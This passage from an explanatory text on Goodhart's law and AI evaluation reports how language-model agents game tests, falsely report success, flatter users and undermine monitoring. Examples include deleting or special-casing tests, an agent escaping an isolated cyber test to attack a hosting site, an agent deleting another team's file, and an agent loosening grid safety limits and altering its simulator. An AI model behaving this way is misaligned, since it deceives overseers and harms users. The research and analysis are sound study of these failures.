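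Developers can avoid a learned score in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but not for advice or stories. Models can game those checks too. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training against its reward model for helpfulness could make a model worse at complex reasoning. It trained a related model, R1-Zero, without a neural reward model, partly because of this risk, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

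A developer who keeps the learned score still has to decide when to stop optimising. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They are right that Gao and colleagues' formulas can't predict the peak for a new proxy from first principles, because *α* and *β* come from measured gold scores. But a developer can often find the peak during training by checking a sample of answers by another method, as HealthBench did for the medical model. Khalaf and colleagues' method calculates the best stopping point for best of *n* from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

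Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that was easier to obtain. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning of the decline in the panel's score.

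### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had done well on most of the company's measures. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

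OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

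OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, but none of them measured flattery. The company also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so it was a poor check on whether training had exploited them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their judgement was the company's most independent check on whether the model behaved as intended, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the evaluation and trial results were good.

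The episode is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve than the experiments are. OpenAI had changed several things at once, each beneficial when considered alone, or so it had seemed, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The trouble may have come from adding a poor proxy rather than from optimising an existing one too hard. In its first statement, an extract of which was reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", which fits either explanation.

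OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery and let some users try new versions before release. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, based on testers' impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

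## AI systems graded by tests and leaderboards

In programming, developers can often replace a learned score with tests. A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code on one input and compares the result with the right answer. For a function that recognises prime numbers, three tests might check that it returns yes for 7, no for 8 and yes for 11. If an honest programmer's function passes all three, it probably works for other numbers too, so developers can use the tests as a measure of whether code works. But a function that returns yes only for 7 and 11 also passes, although it gives the wrong answer for 13.

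Much of this code now comes from *agents*, language models that edit files and run commands over many steps. An agent can often open the test files too. Some agents write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which programmers call special-casing. Some rewrite or delete the tests. More subtly, some return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Special-casing is gaming, since the code does pass the tests. Rewriting a test is closer to false reporting, because the code is still broken and only the result has changed. Researchers call all of these *reward hacking*, or cheating.

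### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

A pass normally looks the same whether the agent earned it or not. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by giving agents tasks that no honest agent could pass. They adapted tasks from two established programming benchmarks, SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software spread over many files, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained puzzles. In one version of each task, they changed the expected answer in a single test so that it contradicted the written instructions. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, for example by requiring the same calculation to give both 4 and 5. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong, so the ideal score was zero.

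GPT-5, the best of the eight models at the original tasks, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. The SWE-bench agents had more tools and more complex tasks, so a model's cheating rate applies only to the setting in which it was measured.

On the LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with looser instructions and 1% of the time with strict ones. The loosest version asked the agent to pass all the tests, so an agent that cheated was partly following instructions. But even without that phrase, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, still cheated more than 85% of the time. Strict instructions helped much less on SWE-bench, where they lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

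Giving agents a way out, by letting them end a task and flag it for a human, worked better there. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Khrushchev offered Ryazan's delegates a similar way out in 1959, but their leader did not take it.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of their honest performance and stopped them from rewriting the tests, but not from special-casing them. Giving agents several attempts and telling them which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Some of the extra passes on solvable tasks may also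 have been cheats.

These rates measure how often agents cheat when they have no honest way to pass. An agent that cheats in that situation may not cheat when it can solve the problem.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode measured cheating on tasks that AI agents could solve honestly. Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, under three sets of instructions. It then audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some agents had looked up published solutions, and others had read the flag from the test system's files.

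Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold but barely affected the scores of others, so ranking models by how often they passed could put them in the wrong order.

Some of this cheating broke no stated rule, because the instructions did not ban searching for solutions until the second set. The third set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Dreadnode's measure of how readily models cheated dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and they switched from searching the web to probing the test system. Kouremetis reports that stricter instructions made four models cheat more. Each model faced only 23 challenges under each set of instructions, so some of those increases could be due to chance.

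An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of such challenges. Audits may differ in what they count, and they also miss some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on known cases of cheating, the monitors caught 86–89% on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One agent described code that contradicted its instructions as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation. Asking the agent is no more reliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes planting known loopholes in ordinary tasks so that software can automatically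 record when an agent uses one.

Outside tests, severe cases seem to be less common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, with no benchmark involved, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and told the user that it had converted the tests. The 2% covers only severe cases that the researchers detected, so it is not directly comparable with the rates from the experiments.

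### How cheating spreads

Harrison could only suspect that Soviet managers learned false reporting from one another. With AI agents, an experimenter can control what each one sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

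Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The example may show an agent a method it would not otherwise have tried, since the prospect of getting away with it can't explain why an agent copies something that has just failed. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat also cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

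Training can make cheating more persistent, because reinforcement learning rewards a successful cheat just as it rewards an honest success. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. In that study, models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

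Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't learn to disobey in order to cheat. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later studies have found gaps in it.

The most serious known case of test gaming came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Rogero adds that earlier that month OpenAI had found the agents misusing an internal system, fixed the weaknesses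 they had exploited, and continued training.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

A more capable agent can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, and Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. But they tested only eight models, and Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Later studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and a benchmark called SpecBench on which they cheated less. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model the group had tested in the same way. METR did not consider the results a reliable measure of what the model could do.

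The widest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal reports:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
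| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models whose weights anyone can download scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the most capable public models, cheated far less than weaker ones in these figures, so greater capability does not always lead to more gaming. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same developer. Capability probably determines which cheats an agent can find, while training strongly influences whether it uses them. A capable model that does cheat may therefore do more damage, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

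Small differences in the table mean little. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might be nearly as good as the OpenAI models or nearly as bad as Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to dismiss as uncertainty. Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. An agent with a low Gray Swan score could still do badly on impossible programming tasks.

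The cheating rate is itself a proxy, and now that it is public, developers have a reason to lower it. Training an agent to behave honestly would do that, but so would training it to recognise this kind of scenario. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder to train on them directly. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

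### Choosing a version for Chatbot Arena

A ranking can also mislead when no model cheats. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, lets anyone type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. By 2025 it had become the best-known ranking of chatbots, and a high place brought press coverage and attention from customers.

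*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. The version that scores highest of 27 may be better than the others or may have been lucky with its voters, and the published score doesn't show which.

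The same developers also received more data. The researchers estimate that Google got 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. The researchers then trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style questions. A developer can therefore train a model to do better on the Arena's questions, but the gain may not carry over to other uses.

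Several of the researchers had a motive to find fault because they worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared in too few contests. The Arena's operators disputed some of the paper's claims but did not deny that private testing took place, and they defended the practice.

LMArena's operators first answered that they published a score only for the model a developer released. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this missed the point, because a developer who sees all the private scores can choose which version to release. According to The Decoder, the operators also denied that submitting many versions automatically gives an advantage. They argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote.

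The operators are right that fresh votes correct for luck, because the new voters don't know the old results. The correction is slower if the old votes still count. Suppose luck puts a version's score 30 points too high after 2,000 votes. If those votes stay in the total, 2,000 new votes reduce the error to about 15 points, and reducing it to 3 takes 18,000 new votes in total. New votes can't correct for a version that wins by pleasing voters in ways that don't make it more useful, since the new voters will like it for the same reasons.

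Meta's entry showed this second problem. In April 2025 the Arena said, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version "customized" to suit human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The Arena added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 of the contested results so that people could judge them.

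An agent that rewrites its tests and a developer who submits 27 versions both produce inflated scores, but they need different remedies. Locking the test files stops the agent but not the developer, whose models may all have answered without cheating. If all 27 scores were published, readers could see that the developer had chosen among them, but not whether an agent had cheated. The two problems can also combine. Suppose one version of an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks properly and passes 2 more by cheating, while another solves 26 and passes 15 more by cheating. A developer who keeps whichever version passes more tests will unintentionally choose the one that cheats more.

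Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every private score permanently and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. LMArena instead kept private testing and promised to state openly that every developer could use it. Open access is fairer to small companies, but if everyone picks their luckiest version, everyone's score is too high. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release, though a developer can avoid the label by testing exactly ten.

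The Arena, which has since dropped "LM" from its name, later tightened its rule after the Llama 4 affair exposed a weakness in it. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tested is identical to the one it will release, and the Arena removes the model if the two differ. This should prevent another swap, but a developer can still tune a model to win votes and then release that same model.

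## Why choosing the highest score also chooses the largest error

If a developer enters 27 equally good versions of a chatbot on a leaderboard, and luck typically moves each score 10 points up or down, the highest score will be about 20 points too high, even though each score on its own was a fair estimate.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They imagined three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a bell-curve error whose standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1, and picks the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their simulated figures. With two options, it averages 0.56 if they are equally good, 0.21 if one is two points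 better, and 0.01 if one is four points better.

### Bell-curve errors

The simplest model of a proxy is

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is a candidate's score, *G* is how well the candidate serves the goal, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is the error, or gap. A candidate can be a job applicant, a chatbot's answer or a government policy. Suppose that *G* and *ξ* both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and that they are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other.

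A score of 4 could come from a goal of 4 and no error, from an error of 4 and an average goal, or from 2 of each. Large values are so rare under a bell curve that the even split is about 55 times as likely as either extreme. On average, half of any score is error. The best of *n* candidates therefore looks like this:

| Candidates | Highest score | Its goal | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
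| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The gap grows without limit as the search widens, but so does the goal, although each added candidate improves it by less. Going from 10 candidates to 100 improves the goal by about 0.7, and so does going from 10,000 to a million.

If the variances of the goal *G* and the error *ξ* differ, the share of a high score that is error is Var(*ξ*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)). With nine times as much variance in the error as in the goal, 90% of the top score is error, though the top scorer is still better than average. Averaging the score with a second, independent measure of the same quality halves the variance of the error. If the goal and error variances were equal to begin with, this raises the goal of the best of 100 from about 1.8 to 2.0.

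Smith and Winkler's remedy was to shrink each estimate towards the average by the amount of error it probably contains. The paper *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, published a year later, used the same kind of analysis, according to a blog post by one of its authors, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In the table, shrinking means halving every score. This gives an unbiased forecast of what the winner is worth but doesn't change the ranking, so the analyst still picks the same winner. The choice changes only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one applicant scores 4 on a test whose error has a variance of 3, and another scores 2.5 on a test whose error has a variance of 0.25. The expected goal is 1 for the first applicant and 2 for the second, so the firm should hire the second, despite the lower score.

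As selection gets stricter, the average goal of the chosen candidates rises, but the score becomes a poorer guide to differences among them. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71 over all candidates, 0.38 among the top 10%, 0.30 among the top 1%, and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. The average goal in those three top groups rises from 1.2 to 1.9 to 2.8. The top scorers have nearly equal scores, so the small differences left between them mean little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in this model the correlation eventually falls to zero, though extremely slowly.

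### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. For example, suppose the goal keeps the same bell curve, but every error is at least 1 and the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. One error in 8 is then above 2, and one in 1,000 is above 10. With the earlier bell curve, an error above 10 would occur about once in 10²³ candidates.

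A candidate with an ordinary goal has about one chance in 1,000 of scoring above 10, because it needs only one huge error. Scoring above 10 with a goal and an error that are both above 5 has a probability of about two in a billion. A very high score is therefore almost certainly a very large error. These are the averages for candidates above each cutoff:

| Score above | Share of candidates | Average error | Average goal |
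|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 100% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.9 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 6.3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 14.5 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.013% | 29.8 | 0.15 |

Mild selection works well here, and choosing roughly the top tenth gives the best result. Each further rise in the cutoff makes the chosen candidates worse, until they are hardly better than a random pick.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in general, if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value of the selected candidates returns to the average for all candidates as the cutoff rises. They also proved that if the error is independent and its tails shrink very fast, as a bell curve's do, the average goal value instead grows without limit, provided that the goal itself has no upper limit.

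With a heavy-tailed error, the correlation between score and goal can even become negative among top scorers, meaning that better candidates tend to have lower scores. In the example, errors above any level *x* average 1.5*x*. A candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error above 10 to score above 10. Such errors average 15, so its score also averages 15. A candidate with a goal of 2 needs an error above only 8. Those errors average 12, so its score averages 14, which is lower than the worse candidate's average.

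El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied power-law errors like this one and suggested a rule of thumb. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a group narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. The example above has a correlation of 0.76, which would put the limit at the top 87%. Yet the goal keeps improving until the selection narrows to about the top 10%, so the rule can be far too cautious.

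The goal's tail matters too. If a few candidates are exceptional and errors are modest, a huge score usually indicates a huge success, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation between score and goal among top scorers then approaches 1. They also describe any power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal's as harmful, which is too strong when the two tails are close. Suppose the chance of a goal above *x* is 1/*x*^3.5 and the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. Only about 1% of the candidates who score above 10,000 do so because of a high goal value, but each of those has a goal above 10,000, which lifts the group's average above 100. At a cutoff of a million, the share is 0.1% and the average is above 1,000. The average goal keeps growing as the cutoff rises, even though nearly all the top scores come from errors.

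### Four outcomes and their names

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into four cases. They examine how raising the cutoff *m* affects the correlation between score and goal among the candidates who pass, and the average goal of those candidates, E[*G* | *M* > *m*].

- *No* Goodhart effect: the correlation stays positive, and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation falls to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
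- *Weak*: the average goal stays below some level that is short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the average goal approaches its minimum.

If the goal has no maximum, approaching the maximum means growing without limit. The weak case is very broad. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the error follows an exponential distribution. Once the cutoff is above 1, raising it further removes the same fraction of candidates at every level of the goal, so the average goal stops changing. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal levels off at 0.90. If the error follows a power law instead, the average goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without selection. Both examples count as weak, though a developer would be content only with the first.

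The three papers also use the same words for different outcomes:

| Situation | Average goal at very high cutoffs | Majka and El-Mhamdi | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bell curves | Grows without limit | Benign | Very weak | No name |
| Independent error with a much heavier tail than the goal | Returns to the average without selection | Weak | Strong | Catastrophic |
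| Error with its heaviest tail among the worst candidates | Falls to its minimum, or without limit | Strong | Infinite | No name |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define "strong" by a negative correlation among the top scorers, while Majka and El-Mhamdi define it by a goal that falls to its minimum. "Catastrophic" also describes a milder failure than it suggests. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier blog post on the same theorems, compares it to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a second task loses its skill at the first but does not become much worse than random. A firm in this position has wasted its effort on selection and would have done better to stop earlier, but its new employees are no worse than applicants picked at random.

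Maier and colleagues treat a strong effect, in which further optimisation harms the goal, as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that the goal is too vague to write down, so nobody can know how heavy the error's tail is, and that errors can grow in any direction the proxy leaves unconstrained. That is a good reason for caution, but the theorems describe what follows from particular distributions and don't establish how often strong effects occur. Not knowing how heavy the tail is also isn't evidence that it is heavy.

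### When the error depends on the goal

If a measure's error is independent of the goal, selecting for high scores can never leave the chosen candidates worse than average on that goal. A candidate that does better on the goal needs less upward error to pass any cutoff, so it is at least as likely to pass. Selection can do harm only if the error is larger, or more variable, for candidates that do badly on the goal.

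This can happen without a heavy tail. Suppose one chatbot answer in 1,000 is pure flattery, which is worth −2 to the user but always scores 6. The values of all other answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores them perfectly. Over all answers, the correlation between score and value to the user is 0.97, which would look excellent in a test.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average goal of the winner |
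|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | −2.0 |

Ten answers seldom include a flattering one, but 10,000 nearly always do, and the flattering answer gets the highest score. The high correlation held for ordinary answers, so it could not be relied on for the rare ones that turn up among thousands.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a goal and an error that follow a joint bell curve, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. At high cutoffs,

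E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The denominator is the variance of the score, so it is positive. The average goal can therefore fall as the score rises only if *a* + *c*, the covariance between score and goal, is negative. Nobody would choose a proxy that was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this case out by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Under a joint bell curve, the average relation between score and goal is a straight line, so a proxy that is useful for ordinary candidates remains useful for extreme ones.

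In their other example, the average goal of the selected candidates does fall towards zero, its minimum, as the cutoff rises. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error follows a power law, with large errors attached mostly to candidates whose goal is close to zero. Surprisingly, the average goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Once the cutoff is high enough, doubling it divides the average goal by 4 if the chance of an error above *x* shrinks like 1/*x*², and by 8 if it shrinks like 1/*x*³. A heavier tail usually makes things worse when the error is independent of the goal, but here the strength of the link between large errors and bad candidates matters more.

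El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit as the cutoff rises. The error has the same variance and averages zero at every level of the goal, so comparing the proxy's average accuracy on good and bad candidates would reveal no difference. The error distributions differ only in their tails, which are heaviest for the worst candidates. Candidates need an enormous error to pass a very high cutoff, so selection favours the worst candidates, who are most likely to have one.

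Kwa and colleagues show that even light-tailed errors can stop progress if they depend on the goal. In their example, goal values follow the standard bell curve. Candidates with a goal value between −1 and 1 have a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else has no error. The highest scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because a large error in that group is more likely than an exceptionally high goal value. As scores rise, the average goal value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because candidates in the middle group with a goal value near 1 need slightly less error than the rest to reach the same score. Their conclusion still holds, since the average levels off instead of growing without limit.

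El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose user comes to like whatever the system has already shown them. The proxy underestimated this habit-forming effect. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the 56,539 achieved by the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommendation systems, but the mechanism is realistic because the system changes the user it is supposed to satisfy.

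### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger model also scored 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores for random text and the larger model's scores for the chatbot's passages looked roughly like bell curves. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text did too.

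Random samples rarely include extreme values, so the researchers also searched for text that the medium model would score as highly as possible. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making the chatbot write it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 and would have required a KL divergence of 13, a very large change in behaviour for such a small gain.

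This is reasonable evidence that these two models' scores lacked heavy tails on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about the error, because the tests measured scores and nobody knew the true value of each text. The search also covered a tiny part of all possible text.

Gao and colleagues found that a gold score rose and then fell as optimisation increased. If errors in reward models were both light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimisation would always help. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, so that text written to exploit the reward model also tends to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the public ones. Dependence seems the better explanation, because flattery and padding raise a score by making an answer worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog version of the paper,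 calls the assumption of independence the weakest part of the earlier work.

### Why a KL penalty may not contain a heavy tail

A KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that it may not work if the scores have a heavy tail, because the model can then get a very high average score while hardly changing its behaviour.

Suppose the chance that an answer scores above *x* is 1/*x*³, as with the errors in the earlier example. An answer that scores above 1,000 then appears once in a billion tries. If training raises its frequency to 1%, the average score rises by about 15 and the KL is 0.15. If training instead makes answers that score above a million appear once in every 100,000 tries, the average score again rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003. By favouring rarer and more extreme answers, training can keep the same gain while the penalty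 shrinks towards zero. Nearly all of the model's answers are unchanged, so if the goal has a light tail, the average goal is no better than before training.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case performance on the goal might also improve.

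A developer could remove the heavy tail by capping the scores, but this causes problems when real outcomes are heavy-tailed too. A trading program with capped rewards would get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests instead capping how much more likely training can make any single action, which still improves the goal when errors have heavy tails. If no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before, a one-in-a-billion answer can rise to at most one in a hundred million. Picking at random from the top tenth of candidates applies the same kind of cap. In the earlier example, it gives an average goal value of about 1.3, compared with 0.15 for candidates who score above 20.

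### When a capable optimiser does worse than random behaviour

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* when pursuing a proxy skilfully is worse than acting without any knowledge. In their model, a designer writes a reward function that rates outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designer cannot change it later. An agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward.

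Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do if it knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a very capable agent pursues a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They focus on situations where the second is much worse than the first, because the present state of the world is fairly good and most other states an agent could bring about are not. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

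Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that a safe reward function must contain. In the simplest version, each possible outcome has a probability *p* of being safe and a probability *a* of being achievable. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability *v*, where *v* is greater than *p*, the reward function must contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*p*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *p*))]

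bits of information about which outcomes are safe. The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to find one safe outcome. The factor 1/*a* arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve. The highest-rated safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The part in brackets is then about 4 bits, and the total is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training. But a person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices alone would need at least 4 billion of them. Marklund and colleagues imagine a much harder case, in which describing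 a single outcome takes terabytes and the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured *p* or *a* for a real system, so the theorem doesn't show whether the requirement is large but achievable or impossible to meet.

The most important assumption is that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Under this assumption, learning that a ten-hour blackout is bad gives no information about an eleven-hour one. Human preferences are far more structured, and a reward model works only because of that structure. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to share the same value, but still treats the groups as independent of each other. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may help little, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, the similar ones probably are too. Their argument doesn't cover inference from one group to another. Someone who has never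 considered a water supply failure can still infer that it is bad from what they think of blackouts.

The theorem also assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the agent optimises it perfectly. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An engineer who noticed this could change the reward, and Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix any one failure once they identify it. They recommend continuing to learn what people want while the agent works. Continued learning would help only if the first serious failure were small enough to recover from. Marklund and colleagues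 note that today's AI systems usually stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximise a reward afterwards. They leave open when such systems are safe.

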